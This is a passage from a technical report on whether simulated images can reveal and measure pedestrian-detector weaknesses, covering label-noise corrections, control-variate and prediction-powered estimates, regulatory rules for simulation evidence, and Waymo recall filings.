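| Child | Adult | 200 | 80 |
| Adult | Adult | 900 | 50 |
| Adult | Child | 100 | 50 |

The model actually misses 170 of 900 children (18.9%) and 130 of 1,100 adults (11.8%), a gap of 7.1 points. The correction still gives 22.9% and 8.6%, a gap of 14.3 points, which is less accurate than the uncorrected gap of 10 points. With a different pattern of mistakes, the correction could also understate the gap.

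Gannamaneni and colleagues found that the assumption did not always hold in their experiments. Their complete formula has terms to account for this, but calculating them requires the model's miss rates for correctly and incorrectly labelled people. Measuring those rates takes extensive checking by hand, so their search for weak subgroups leaves these terms out.

### How well the correction worked

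The researchers first tried the correction on an artificial table with 200,000 rows instead of images. They planted weaknesses in some subgroups, corrupted the labels, and repeated this 100 times at each of three levels of label quality. With good labels, a search found nearly the same weak subgroups with or without the correction. With poor labels, the uncorrected search found only a few of them. Combining the results of the corrected and uncorrected searches recovered most of them, with some false alarms. The researchers corrupted the labels at random, so this trial did not test what happens when CLIP and the model make errors on the same people.

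They then used CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity pictures with existing human labels. The tested model had to recognise that each picture showed a person, and it often failed when the person wore a hat. For women in hats, the true error rate was 69%. The estimate from CLIP's labels was 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%. For people in hats without a beard, the corrected estimate was too high, at 69% compared with a true rate of 51%. The correction also removed a false finding about pale skin, an attribute that CLIP recognises poorly.

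The driving and railway datasets have no human labels for these attributes, so nobody can check the corrected rates in the same way. Several of them look doubtful:

- On BDD100k, all five of the weakest subgroups for a Faster R-CNN detector consisted of people who were *not* blurry. Blur should make detection harder. The precision of the two blur labels was only 0.48 and 0.71, so the correction multiplied any difference between these groups by about five.
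- On Cityscapes, a segmentation model had a corrected error rate of 5.9% for dark-skinned people, against an average of 1.5%. Only 55% of the people whom CLIP labelled as dark-skinned really were. It may have given this label to people standing in shadow, who are also harder to segment.
- On RailSem19, a model had a corrected error rate of 87% for young people, against an average of 64%. For young people with dark skin, the results list 100%, but the reported difference from the average implies about 110%, which is impossible.

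The occlusion result is more convincing because BDD100k labels occlusion. Occluded pedestrians also appear in that detector's weakest subgroup, though again combined with "not blurry".

### The same detector designs on both kinds of image

Any comparison between a CARLA experiment and the audit involves different models. Bayzidi, Smajić and colleagues (2022) came closer to a direct comparison in *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*. They trained six detector designs on simulated images from the KI Absicherung project, then trained five of these further on photographs from CityPersons. They tested the detectors on 145,518 simulated images and 500 real ones. Smajić reports the results at greater length.

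They define a performance-limiting factor as one that lowers detection performance at certain values even when the training data contain enough examples. Smajić used graphs to rate the severity of 21 possible factors as none, low, medium or high. Fourteen could be measured in both datasets, and ten of these received the same rating in both. Occlusion was severe in both, as was a weak edge between a person and the background, which might occur when someone in a black coat stands in front of a dark wall.

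But a factor with the same rating in both datasets can still affect detection differently. Distance was a medium factor in both, and detection declined as people got farther away. In simulation, however, the detectors did worse on people very close to the camera, while on real images they did best on these people. In simulation, occlusion had little effect until about 40% of a person was hidden, whereas on real images performance fell more or less steadily from the start. This difference may come partly from errors in Smajić's occlusion estimates for the real images.

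Other factors had different effects in simulation and on real images. The number of visible pixels strongly affected detection on real images but had almost no effect in simulation. In simulation, the share of pedestrians detected fell by more than 30% for very bright figures. Brightness had no clear effect on the detection of real pedestrians, though the 500 real images may be too few to show one.

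The study's main weakness is that the extra training changed the detectors. If a problem appears only in simulation, the simulator may have caused it, or training on the photographs may have removed it. Testing the detectors trained on CityPersons on the simulated test images too would help separate these explanations.

### Where simulated and real findings agree

| Attribute | Simulated images | Real images | Comparison |
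|---|---|---|---|
| Age | CARLA's child figures scored very low at night | Detectors missed children about 20 points more often | Same direction |
| Skin tone | Most white figures in CARLA scored lower than brown and tanned ones | Almost no average gap in the audit; worse for dark skin with CLIP labels on Cityscapes | Conflicting |
| Distance | Worse far away and very close | Worse far away, best very close | Same direction except close up |
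| Occlusion | Steep decline after about 40% | Steady decline | Same direction |
| Light | Collapse at night in CARLA; about 10% worse with a low sun in the KI Absicherung images | Miss rate for adults doubled at night | Same direction |

The effect of occlusion also depends on distance. In the simulated streets of *Synscapes* (2018), a person 10 metres away and 80% hidden was as hard to detect as a fully visible person more than 50 metres away. Beyond 40 metres, hiding part of a person made no further difference. Two datasets could therefore show different average occlusion effects just because one has more people far from the camera.

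*The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022) tested seven detectors at occlusion levels from 0 to 99% and found that they performed worse as less of the person was visible. It also notes that earlier studies defined the level of occlusion inconsistently, which makes their results hard to combine.

The agreement on distance, occlusion and darkness is reassuring but not very informative. Almost any camera model should do worse when a person is small, hidden or badly lit, as developers would expect without a simulator. Skin tone is a better test because the answer isn't obvious beforehand, and there the results conflict. This doesn't prove that CARLA is wrong about skin tone, since its simulated pedestrians also differ in clothing and build.

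The agreement on age falls in between. Detectors may do badly on children in both settings because children are small. Or the models tested in CARLA may fail on its six particular child figures, while the audit's detectors fail because real children run, crouch and wear different clothes.

The sizes of the effects can't be compared because too much else differs. The CARLA models were trained on simulated images and scored by IoU on the pixels they marked, while the audit tested public detectors and counted how often they missed clearly visible people. CLIP's "young" label also covers a slightly different group from the audit's "child" label. A stricter study would run the audit's eight detectors, unchanged, on simulated pedestrians who are at least 50 pixels tall and hardly hidden. It could then check whether the detectors with the largest age gaps on real images also have the largest gaps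 in simulation. Unequal offsets could still distort the gaps, but the models and selection rules would be the same.

### Repairing the suspected weakness

The repair loop that Gannamaneni and colleagues sketched for CARLA can also serve as a test on real images. A developer who believes that a model was trained on too few examples of children adds more, retrains the model, and measures its miss rate on real images of other children. If the shortage caused the weakness, the miss rate should fall.

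The test needs comparison models because retraining can help for other reasons. A weakness may come from one training run and disappear with a new random seed. More data of any kind may also help. *What is Holding Back Convnets for Detection?* (2015) found that extra training data improved overall performance, even when the images were synthetic. The table shows invented results for a model that originally missed 40% of children and 20% of adults.

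| Retrained with | Children missed | Adults missed |
|---|---|---|
| No new images | 39% | 20% |
| 2,000 images of adults | 33% | 18% |
| 2,000 images of children | 30% | 19% |

The miss rate for children fell by 10 percentage points, but only 3 of those points came from adding children rather than adults. If the test set contains 400 children, 3 points is a difference of 12 children, which could easily be due to chance. The developer would have to repeat each retraining several times and probably find more test images. The test children should also come from streets and recordings that are not in the training images, or the model may do better just because it has seen the same places.

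Even a clear improvement does not prove that the original finding was right. The new images may help because they contain more small people, in which case images of distant adults might have worked as well. Detection of children can also improve without having been weak before. To show that it was weak on real roads, the developer needs the miss rates for children and adults from before the repair. Comparing these rates shows whether the simulated finding transfers, and the repair adds evidence about its cause.

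A failed repair is also hard to interpret. If the new images are synthetic, they may not have looked real enough to help. Or more data may not fix the weakness, as when a distant child covers only a few pixels. The 2015 study found that deeper networks performed better overall but had the same weaknesses on small, hidden and cut-off objects.

In Smajić's results, the detectors did badly on people with unusually wide or narrow bounding boxes, which were rare in both training sets. Smajić counts box shape as a limiting factor but attributes the problem mainly to this shortage. Adding real images of people sitting, kneeling or lying down to the training data would show how much of the weakness remains once the detectors have enough examples.

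## Estimating real failure rates from many synthetic and few real images

A developer who wants to know how often a model misses children on real roads may have 20,000 synthetic images of children but only 200 labelled real ones. If the model misses 24 of the 200 real children, the estimated miss rate is 12%, with a standard error of √(0.12 × 0.88/200), or 2.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7.5% to 16.5%. The synthetic images alone would give a much narrower interval, but around the wrong value if synthetic children are easier or harder to detect than real ones. The developer can still use them to narrow the real interval without assuming that the simulator's miss rate is right.

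### Correcting for an unusually hard sample

The method requires a synthetic twin of each real image, showing the same scene. Suppose the model misses 16% of the children in the 200 twins but only 14% in the full synthetic set. The 200 scenes are then probably a little harder than usual, which means that the real figure of 12% is probably a little too high. The developer subtracts part of the difference:

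estimate = real average − β × (twin average − full synthetic average)

With β = 0.66, the estimate is 12 − 0.66 × (16 − 14) = 10.7%. A constant offset in the simulator does not change the estimate. If the simulator added another 5 points to both synthetic averages, the difference between them would still be 2 points.

Statisticians call the twin's result a *control variate*. To find the best β, let Y be 1 if the model misses a child in the real image and 0 if it finds the child, and let S be the same for the twin. If the synthetic set is very large, its average is practically exact, and the variance of an estimate from n pairs is

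[Var(Y) − 2β Cov(Y, S) + β² Var(S)] / n

This is smallest when β = Cov(Y, S)/Var(S). Putting that value into the formula gives

(1 − ρ²) × Var(Y)/n

where ρ is the correlation between Y and S. The variance of the plain real average is Var(Y)/n, so the twins reduce it by the factor 1 − ρ². In the example, a correlation of 0.7 gives β = 0.66 and reduces the standard error from 2.3 points to 2.3 × √0.51, or about 1.6. Without twins, the developer would need 392 real children for the same precision.

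The synthetic set doesn't have to be very large. With k synthetic images besides the twins, ρ² in the formula becomes ρ² × k/(k + n). The standard error is 1.7 points with 2,000 extra images and just under 1.65 with 20,000. A small asset library is also less of a problem than in a purely simulated test. If the twins and the full set use CARLA's six child figures in the same proportions, the figures' peculiarities affect both averages equally and cancel out, although they may lower the correlation.

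The correlation of 0.7 is an assumption, because Rosenzweig and colleagues measured it on the IoU of real and generated images, not on misses. A yes-or-no result discards much of the information in a score. If the IoU values of real children and their twins follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.7, and the lowest 12% in each set count as misses, the correlation between misses is only about 0.42. The standard error then falls to 2.1 points instead of 1.6. At a correlation of 0.42, the model also misses the twins of about half the real children it misses. A correlation of 0.7 between misses would require about 74%.

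A developer can recover some of the lost information by using the detector's confidence score on the twin as S. The formula allows S to be any number calculated from the synthetic image, even if Y is only a hit or miss.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a related, more general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many machine predictions. The method averages all the predictions, then subtracts their average error on the cases with trusted measurements. Here the synthetic result serves as the prediction. The synthetic average is 14%, and the twins overstate the real miss rate by 16 − 12 = 4 points, so the estimate is 10%. For an average, this is the control-variate formula with β fixed at 1. The method also covers medians and regression coefficients, and its intervals are valid even when the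 predictions are inaccurate.

In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to older methods in survey statistics and point out that the original version can be less precise than ignoring the predictions. In the example, this happens when the correlation is below about 0.53. At 0.42, the standard error would be 2.6 points, compared with 2.3 from the real images alone.

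A later version, PPI++, avoids this in large samples by estimating the best weight from the data. But that estimate is uncertain when real cases are scarce. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated that for normally distributed data, PPI++ improves on the real average only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of real cases. The threshold is 0.07 with 200 real cases and 0.24 with 20.

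Using the same cases to choose the weight and to calculate the interval can also make it too narrow. In a test on protein data with 20 trusted labels, such intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. The remedy is to split the cases in half, choose the weight on one half, apply it to the other, then swap the halves and average the results. This raises the threshold for 20 cases to 0.35.

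### Savings measured on cars and robots

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested control variates on recorded drives and on a walking robot. The main driving test at the chip company NVIDIA used a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. SureSim, the method in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025), applies prediction-powered inference to robot arms that pick up objects.

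| Test | Real–simulated pairs | Correlation | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim2Val: distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections | 138 | 0.995 | 83% less variance |
| Sim2Val: how well a walking robot keeps to a set speed | 200 | 0.07 | 0.3% less variance |
| SureSim: robot arm trained on one object | 60 | 0.72 | over 25% fewer real trials |
| SureSim: robot arm with a general-purpose model, four start positions | 60 | 0.59 | over 20% fewer real trials |
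| SureSim: the same model, three start positions | 60 | −0.05 | none |

The intersection result is close to the best possible. With 781 extra simulated scenes, even a perfect correlation would have reduced the variance by only 781/(781 + 138), or 85%. Matching the precision of the actual result without the simulator would have taken 807 real scenes. But the distance to the nearest vehicle depends heavily on where the traffic was, which the simulator copies from the recording. Whether a model misses a pedestrian may depend on a few dark pixels that the reconstruction gets wrong, so correlations for perception failures will probably be much lower.

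For the walking robot, Luo and colleagues trained a small model to predict the real result from the simulated result and the commanded speed. Training on 50 of the 200 pairs raised the correlation to 0.62. They report that matching the resulting precision without simulation would take 38% more real tests. That figure appears to leave out the 50 training pairs. Compared with an estimate from all 200 real tests, the variance fell by only about 6%.

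According to the formula, a correlation of 0.72 should roughly halve the number of real trials, but SureSim saved only a quarter. It fixes the weight at 1, and its intervals are wider because they are valid for small samples without any assumption about the shape of the data's distribution. Badithela and colleagues warn that Sim2Val's intervals have no such guarantee. When they used one simulator to stand in for the real world, adding simulations could reduce the share of Sim2Val-style intervals that contained the true value.

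Twins are hard to make for many scenes, and *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of the method that doesn't need them. A network is trained to predict the real result from a description of the scene, using any related data, such as simulations or tests of older software. The estimate is the network's average prediction over scenes from the target setting, corrected by its average error on real cases that it was not trained on. In one test, the method estimated the average path error in Germany of a driving model trained in the United States. It used earlier American tests and 86,848 German scenes without test results, and reduced the variance of the estimate by 15–20%. In another test, with data from five earlier versions of a driving model, the variance fell by 38.4%, though this test used detailed simulation in place of real driving.

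This approach is hard to apply to missed pedestrians. It needs many real images of children, although nobody has to record whether the model detects them. Someone still has to locate the children, and a developer who used the model itself to do this would leave out the ones it misses.

### How many real children a test needs

In *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, Chen, Guo and Li (2026) turn the variance formulas into sample sizes. Their rule of thumb is that good predictions reduce the number of trusted labels needed by a fraction of about ρ². The table applies their approach to misses. The last column gives the number of trusted labels needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 12% for children and 8% for adults, at the usual 5% significance level. All values assume a very large synthetic set for each group.

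| Correlation between real and synthetic misses | Standard error with 200 real children (points) | Real children needed for an interval of ±3 points | Real children and real adults needed, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 450 | 880 |
| 0.42 | 2.1 | 370 | 725 |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 230 | 450 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 86 | 170 |

Comparing two groups' miss rates takes more real cases than estimating one, because both rates are uncertain. But real images of adults are easier to find than those of children, so a developer can use more adults to reduce the number of children needed. With 10,000 labelled adults and no synthetic images, about 540 children would be enough instead of 880.

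The correlation also has to hold within each group. If the simulator reproduces misses well for adults but poorly for children, the developer needs more real images of children than a pooled correlation implies. Chen and colleagues therefore calculate the saving in real images separately for each group.

### When the synthetic set has too many hard scenes

The correction works only if the twins and the full synthetic set have the same mix of scenes. They often don't, because developers use simulation to get more of the rare and difficult cases.

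Suppose 20% of real children and 20% of the twins appear at dusk, but the developer has filled half of the synthetic set with dusk scenes. In synthetic images, the model misses 30% of children at dusk and 10% by day. Its miss rate is therefore 14% in the twins (0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10) and 20% in the full set (0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10). Because the twins' rate is lower, the formula treats the 200 real scenes as unusually easy and raises the estimate from 12% to 12 − 0.66 × (14 − 20), or about 16%. The real scenes were in fact typical, so the correction adds an error of about 4 points.

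*Reweighting* fixes this. Each dusk image gets a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and each daytime image a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The weighted synthetic average is 0.5 × 0.4 × 30 + 0.5 × 1.6 × 10 = 14%, the same as the average for the twins, and the estimate returns to 12%.

The weights correct only for recorded properties, and they depend on knowing how common those properties are on real roads. The 200 real images give only a rough idea of how often children appear at dusk.

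The real images may be a skewed sample too. In *Sim2Val*, Luo and colleagues assume a representative sample but acknowledge that companies often collect data from interesting or safety-critical scenes. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) accounts for differences between labelled and unlabelled data by weighting each labelled case according to the odds that a similar case is labelled. This weighting reduces precision. If half of the 200 real children appeared at dusk instead of a representative 20%, the weighted sample would be worth roughly 147 representative children.

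A developer should also not tune the simulator on the 200 pairs and then use the same pairs for the correction. The tuned simulator would reproduce those real images more closely than new ones, so the interval would be too narrow. Song and colleagues show the same mistake with house prices, where reusing a prediction model's training data produced intervals that contained the true value too rarely.

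### Subgroups with no real cases

None of these methods works for a subgroup that is missing from the real data. If the developer has no real images of children at dusk, calculating the weight for that group would require dividing by zero. The general condition is called positivity, which Song and colleagues describe as every subpopulation having a non-negligible chance of being labelled.

More synthetic images can't replace the missing real ones, because they measure only the simulated miss rate, which is the sum of the real miss rate and the offset. The developer can estimate the offset from other groups, but only by assuming how the groups' offsets are related. Suppose the simulated miss rate for children at dusk is 14%, and the measured offsets are 1 point for adults by day, 4 for adults at dusk and 3 for children by day. If dusk adds the same 3 points for children as for adults, the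 offset for children at dusk is 6 points and their real miss rate is 14 − 6 = 8%. But offsets often differ between groups, and the simulator may draw small figures especially badly in low light, so it's more honest to give a range. If the developer has good reason to think the offset lies between −2 and 8 points, the real rate lies between 6% and 16%, and rendering more images won't narrow that range.

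Generating the missing group from real images of other people has the same problem. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) analyses a method that changes one attribute in every test image, for example by making every patient in a medical dataset appear female. The estimate for a rare group then draws on the whole test set, which greatly reduces its variance. But the estimate is unbiased only if the model that edits the images correctly represents how the attribute affects them. To test on children at dusk, the model would have to depict them as they really look in that light.

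When only a few real cases are available, synthetic images alone can give a better estimate than real images alone. In the chest-scan study, *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, the small real test set was off by 0.183 on average for subgroups with fewer than 1,500 images, more than twice as much as the generated images. For larger subgroups, it was off by 0.070, less than half as much as the generated images. In the pedestrian example, an offset of 5 points causes about as much error as sampling only 42 real children. With fewer children than that, the synthetic miss rate would usually be closer to the truth, but the developer would need some evidence that the offset is no larger than 5 points.

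### When the model misses nobody

When the model finds every child in the real sample, the usual formula gives a miss rate of 0% with a standard error of zero, which is too optimistic. The control variate can't correct this, because Y never varies in the sample and so has no measurable correlation with S.

A developer can still calculate an upper limit. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of finding all n children is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

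(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the *rule of three*, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With no misses among 200 children, the true miss rate could be as high as 1.5%, and with 30 children, nearly 10%. Kalra and Paddock's calculation of failure-free miles uses the same equation.

To show that a model's miss rate is below 1%, a developer needs to test it on images of about 300 real children, and it must detect all of them. A model with a true miss rate of 0.5% is within that limit but has only a 22% chance of passing the test. To have an 80% chance, its true miss rate must be below about 0.07%.

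These also have to be 300 different children, not 300 frames from a ten-second video of one child crossing the street.

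## What standards, regulators and companies accept as simulated evidence

Even if a model detects all 300 real children and does well on simulated ones, someone still has to decide whether this is enough to put the car on the road. Regulators increasingly ask for a *safety case*. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, describes this as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to sell.

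For the child behind the parked van, the claim might be that the car avoids hitting children who step into the road at dusk. The argument would be that the perception model detects them early enough for the car to brake. The evidence would be test results, some of them simulated.

### Where a simulated subgroup test fits in

Searching for faults requires less accuracy from a simulator than any other use. Hagn and Grau's simulated images suggested that two detectors miss kneeling children, and a developer can check this by testing the detectors on photographs of real children kneeling. If the simulator was wrong, the developer has wasted a few days. But a search that finds no faults is weak evidence of safety, because the simulated children may be easier to detect than real ones.

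A developer can also use simulation to show that its tests covered the conditions in which the car will drive. The image labels must then be correct. An image labeled "child at dusk" that shows a teenager at noon adds nothing to the coverage of children at dusk. The scene must also be about as hard as a real one for a pass to be useful evidence.

Estimating a failure rate requires the most evidence. To claim that a model misses fewer than 1% of children at dusk, a developer needs the right mix of scenes, enough different child figures, and real images to measure the gap between simulated and real miss rates. A gap of 5 percentage points hardly matters when searching for subgroups with a 40% miss rate, but it is five times the 1% limit.

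### The ISO standards

ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as when a camera works perfectly but the model misses a child. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them, and calls for developers to reduce the risk from hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. A simulated subgroup test can reveal hazardous scenarios that the developer did not know about.

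ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to AI components in road vehicles. It covers the data used to train and test them, including whether the data represent what the components will encounter in use. A developer who tests on six simulated child figures would have trouble arguing that they represent children in general. The document is provisional, and ISO will review it three years after publication.

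Both documents leave the developer to set the acceptance criteria. Neither contains a list of pedestrian subgroups with a maximum miss rate for each.

### The European rules

The EU's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, and its current version dates from March 2026. Manufacturers may test in simulation, on test tracks and on public roads, but approval may not rest on simulation alone. The approval authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, including one with a pedestrian dummy standing in the lane and one with a dummy crossing it at 5 km/h.

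The regulation also sets out how a manufacturer should show that its simulation tools are credible. Among other things, the manufacturer must:

- compare simulated and real results, for which the regulation suggests detection rate as one possible measure
- justify the difference it tolerates between the two
- estimate the uncertainty in the simulated results and, where necessary, add a safety margin
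- keep every version of the tools that produced data for certification.

The regulation sets no numerical tolerance and leaves the manufacturer to propose one. It does require the validation scenarios to be sufficient to ensure that the tools perform the same way in other scenarios. This is a demanding requirement for perception. Safaei and colleagues' benchmark gives little reason to assume that a model relies on the same parts of the image whenever its outputs match, and the regulation has no requirement about which parts a model relies on.

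Comparing overall detection rates would also miss most subgroup problems. If children at dusk make up 2% of pedestrians and the simulator raises the detection rate for them alone by 20 percentage points, the overall rate rises by 0.4 points. Many manufacturers would probably consider that excellent agreement between simulated and real results.

The regulation's provisions on physical tests, simulation tools and reporting do not require separate results by age, clothing or skin tone. The pass criteria do, however, have to work across the range of brightness in which the vehicle operates. The manufacturer also has to satisfy the authority that the vehicle remains safe in untested conditions.

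Even the definition of unreasonable risk averages across people, comparing the overall risk to occupants and other road users with that of a manually driven vehicle in similar situations. Automated cars that injured more children than human drivers do could still pass if they injured far fewer adults. An authority might well object, but it could not base its objection on this definition.

The closest thing to a subgroup test appears in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which adds requirements for cars that park themselves. Testers place the "smallest relevant object" in the car's path, for example behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp, and the car must stop. The object represents the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to.

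This tests size directly, which may matter more than age. But the manufacturer specifies the object, and the definition refers to what the system can already detect. A system that fails to detect toddlers could pass with a dummy the size of a ten-year-old unless the authority objects to the choice or asks for more tests.

### The new UN regulation

The United Nations has written rules meant to apply much more widely. According to UN News (2026), they require manufacturers to show that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria. Countries voted for the rules in June 2026, but they are not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the underlying agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the rules will take effect as UN Regulation 185 around the end of January 2027.

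A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, is meant for countries with other approval systems, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, asked for public comment on the draft in January, partly to help it decide how the text might relate to future US rules.

The UN rules rely heavily on the manufacturer's own argument. In a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail tests. In a separate note that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the European Commission proposed explaining that the assessor's confirmatory tests may be virtual, and expected such tests to stay within what the simulation tools can do.

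This flexibility is useful because a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date and manufacturers would tune their cars to it. But it also means that a subgroup is likely to get attention only if the manufacturer includes it in the safety case or an assessor asks about it. An assessor who doesn't know about the 20-point age gap in Li and colleagues' audit may accept an average miss rate instead of asking for rates by height and light.

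The details may still change. A new UN working group will meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its agenda includes safety cases and end-to-end systems, in which one network handles everything from camera image to driving decision.

### What companies say about learned worlds

Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service, presented a world model called Apollo World on 3 November 2026. Baidu says the model generates camera and lidar data together, and that its simulated pedestrians and drivers react to the car. DoNews' *萝卜快跑背后，百度正在训练另一个世界* (2026) reports Baidu's claims that a car can complete an entire taxi trip in this simulated world and that the system covers about 100,000 virtual kilometres a day.

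Baidu also proposes five criteria for judging such models. The future should follow from the past, and the generated world should respond to the car's actions, obey physics, stay consistent over long periods and run fast enough for the driving software. None of these criteria involves running the same perception model on real and generated images and comparing its mistakes, so a generated world could meet all five and still contain children who are unusually easy to detect.

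Baidu still tests on roads. Yang Ze, who leads its world model team, says in Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026) that each version of the driving model covers more than 700,000 km on average with a safety operator on board. Baidu releases a version to passengers only if no dangerous situation occurs. By the rule of three, 700,000 km without such a situation is still compatible with a rate as high as one every 233,000 km. For a condition that makes up 1% of the distance, the rate could be as high as one every 2,300 km driven in that condition.

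At Baidu's stated rate, Apollo World would produce 700,000 virtual kilometres in a week. How many real kilometres these could replace depends on how well simulated results agree with results on real roads, and the daily distance doesn't measure that agreement.

Waymo's public examples also emphasise variety. DoNews describes scenes from Waymo's world model that include a tornado, a flooded neighbourhood and an elephant on the road. These scenes show what the model can generate and are useful for finding faults, but they are not evidence that a detector would do as well in a real flood as in a simulated one. Waymo's strongest published results come from its driving record, which has too few pedestrian injuries to split by age or lighting conditions.

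The comparisons of real and simulated results for NVIDIA's simulator and for ZYT-World come closer to validation, but neither gives a miss rate for children or for people at dusk.

### From a missed pedestrian to a dangerous manoeuvre

Most of the subgroup tests described so far are *offline*, meaning the model processes fixed images and testers score its output. The EU regulation distinguishes *open-loop* tests, in which the virtual world does not respond to the system's actions, from *closed-loop* tests, in which it does. In the Gasgoo article, Wang Liang, Baidu's chief R&D architect, illustrates why the difference matters. If new software changes lanes a second earlier than the old version did, the other cars in a replayed recording do not react, and the rest of the test no longer makes sense.

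An offline miss rate also doesn't measure when the misses occur. Suppose a child steps out 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the camera records 30 images per second. Two models each miss the child in ten of the first 90 images. One model's misses are scattered, so software that tracks objects over time can fill the gaps. With a second to react and firm braking, the car then stops about two metres short of the child.

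The other model has the same 11% miss rate, but it misses the first ten images in a row. The car travels another 4.6 metres before it starts to react, and it hits the child at about 20 km/h.

Many misses have no consequences because the pedestrian is walking away from the road, lidar detects them, or the car is already stopping for a red light. But small errors can add up. If a steering model's heading is always one degree too far to the left and nothing corrects it, a car at 50 km/h drifts almost a metre in four seconds. If the one-degree errors alternate between left and right, they cancel out, yet the average size of the error on recorded images is the same in both cases.

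*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) compared how driving networks performed on recorded data and in a simulator. Networks with the same prediction error on recorded data could differ greatly in how well they drove. Choosing the test data and the error measure more carefully made results on recorded data a better predictor of driving performance.

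Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) studied steering networks in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* They found that large offline errors always led to safety violations in closed-loop simulation, but many violations appeared only in the closed loop. A network's offline errors were also similar on simulated and real images. This similarity is encouraging for simulation, but it applies to overall steering error, not to differences between subgroups.

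Both studies tested networks that control the car directly. A separate pedestrian detector feeds a tracker and a planner, which can compensate for some errors and amplify others, so the results don't transfer exactly. A developer who finds that a detector misses more children should therefore also run the scene in a closed loop with the complete driving system. If the car still brakes in time, the weakness is less urgent, but it reduces the safety margin.

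### What Waymo's recalls show

When a deployed car does something dangerous, the manoeuvre alone doesn't show whether perception failed. Waymo's recall filings give unusually concrete examples.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit on 20 April. The car detected the water, slowed down and drove on. Waymo's first remedy, which did not require better detection, was to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely.

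The construction-zone recall has more than one cause. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs that they had not recognised. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo says that in the Bay Area cases the system gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

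NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers an earlier recall of cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus with flashing lights and then set off again too soon.

| Situation | What the cars did | Did they detect the hazard? |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded road | slowed down but drove on | yes |
| Closed ramps in Phoenix | drove past the signs | no |
| Closed lanes near San Francisco | drove between the cones | unclear |
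| School buses | stopped or slowed, then set off too soon | apparently, at least at first |

Only the Phoenix events look like clear recognition failures, and even there a better map of planned closures could have kept the cars away. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a commentary on the recall, cautions against treating the events simply as a defect of world models.

The filings do not describe what Waymo had simulated beforehand. Nobody may have built a scene like the Phoenix ramps, the software may have passed in simulation because the simulated signs were easier to read, or engineers may have seen the problem and underestimated it. Only the second explanation would mean that the images had misled them. Waymo could find out by rebuilding the ramps in its simulator and running the April software again. If the simulated car also drove past the signs, the simulator was good enough and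 the test programme had lacked the scene.

The number of events is a poor measure of how common the problem was. All 13 happened on three days, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Every car runs much the same software, so one confusing closure can cause the same error in several cars in a row, much as one badly detected pedestrian figure can produce hundreds of misses in a simulator. The filing also omits the number of closures that Waymo's cars handled correctly, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

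The recalls are better evidence of how hard it is to check a repair. By 29 June, Waymo had installed software on all its driverless cars that was meant to recognise construction zones better and give them higher priority. After more cars entered closed lanes in November, it issued two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one because cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488. Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

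The school-bus repair is also in doubt. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the regulator began examining the repair on 6 November 2026 because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the new software. Either the repair did not cover all the causes, or Waymo did not test it in some situations that its cars later encountered.

A weakness in detecting one subgroup would be much harder to notice this way. Anyone can see a robotaxi in a closed lane, but a car that detects children slightly later than adults will usually just brake harder. The EU's reporting rules are unlikely to reveal the difference either, because manufacturers report their yearly figures as totals per hour or kilometre driven.
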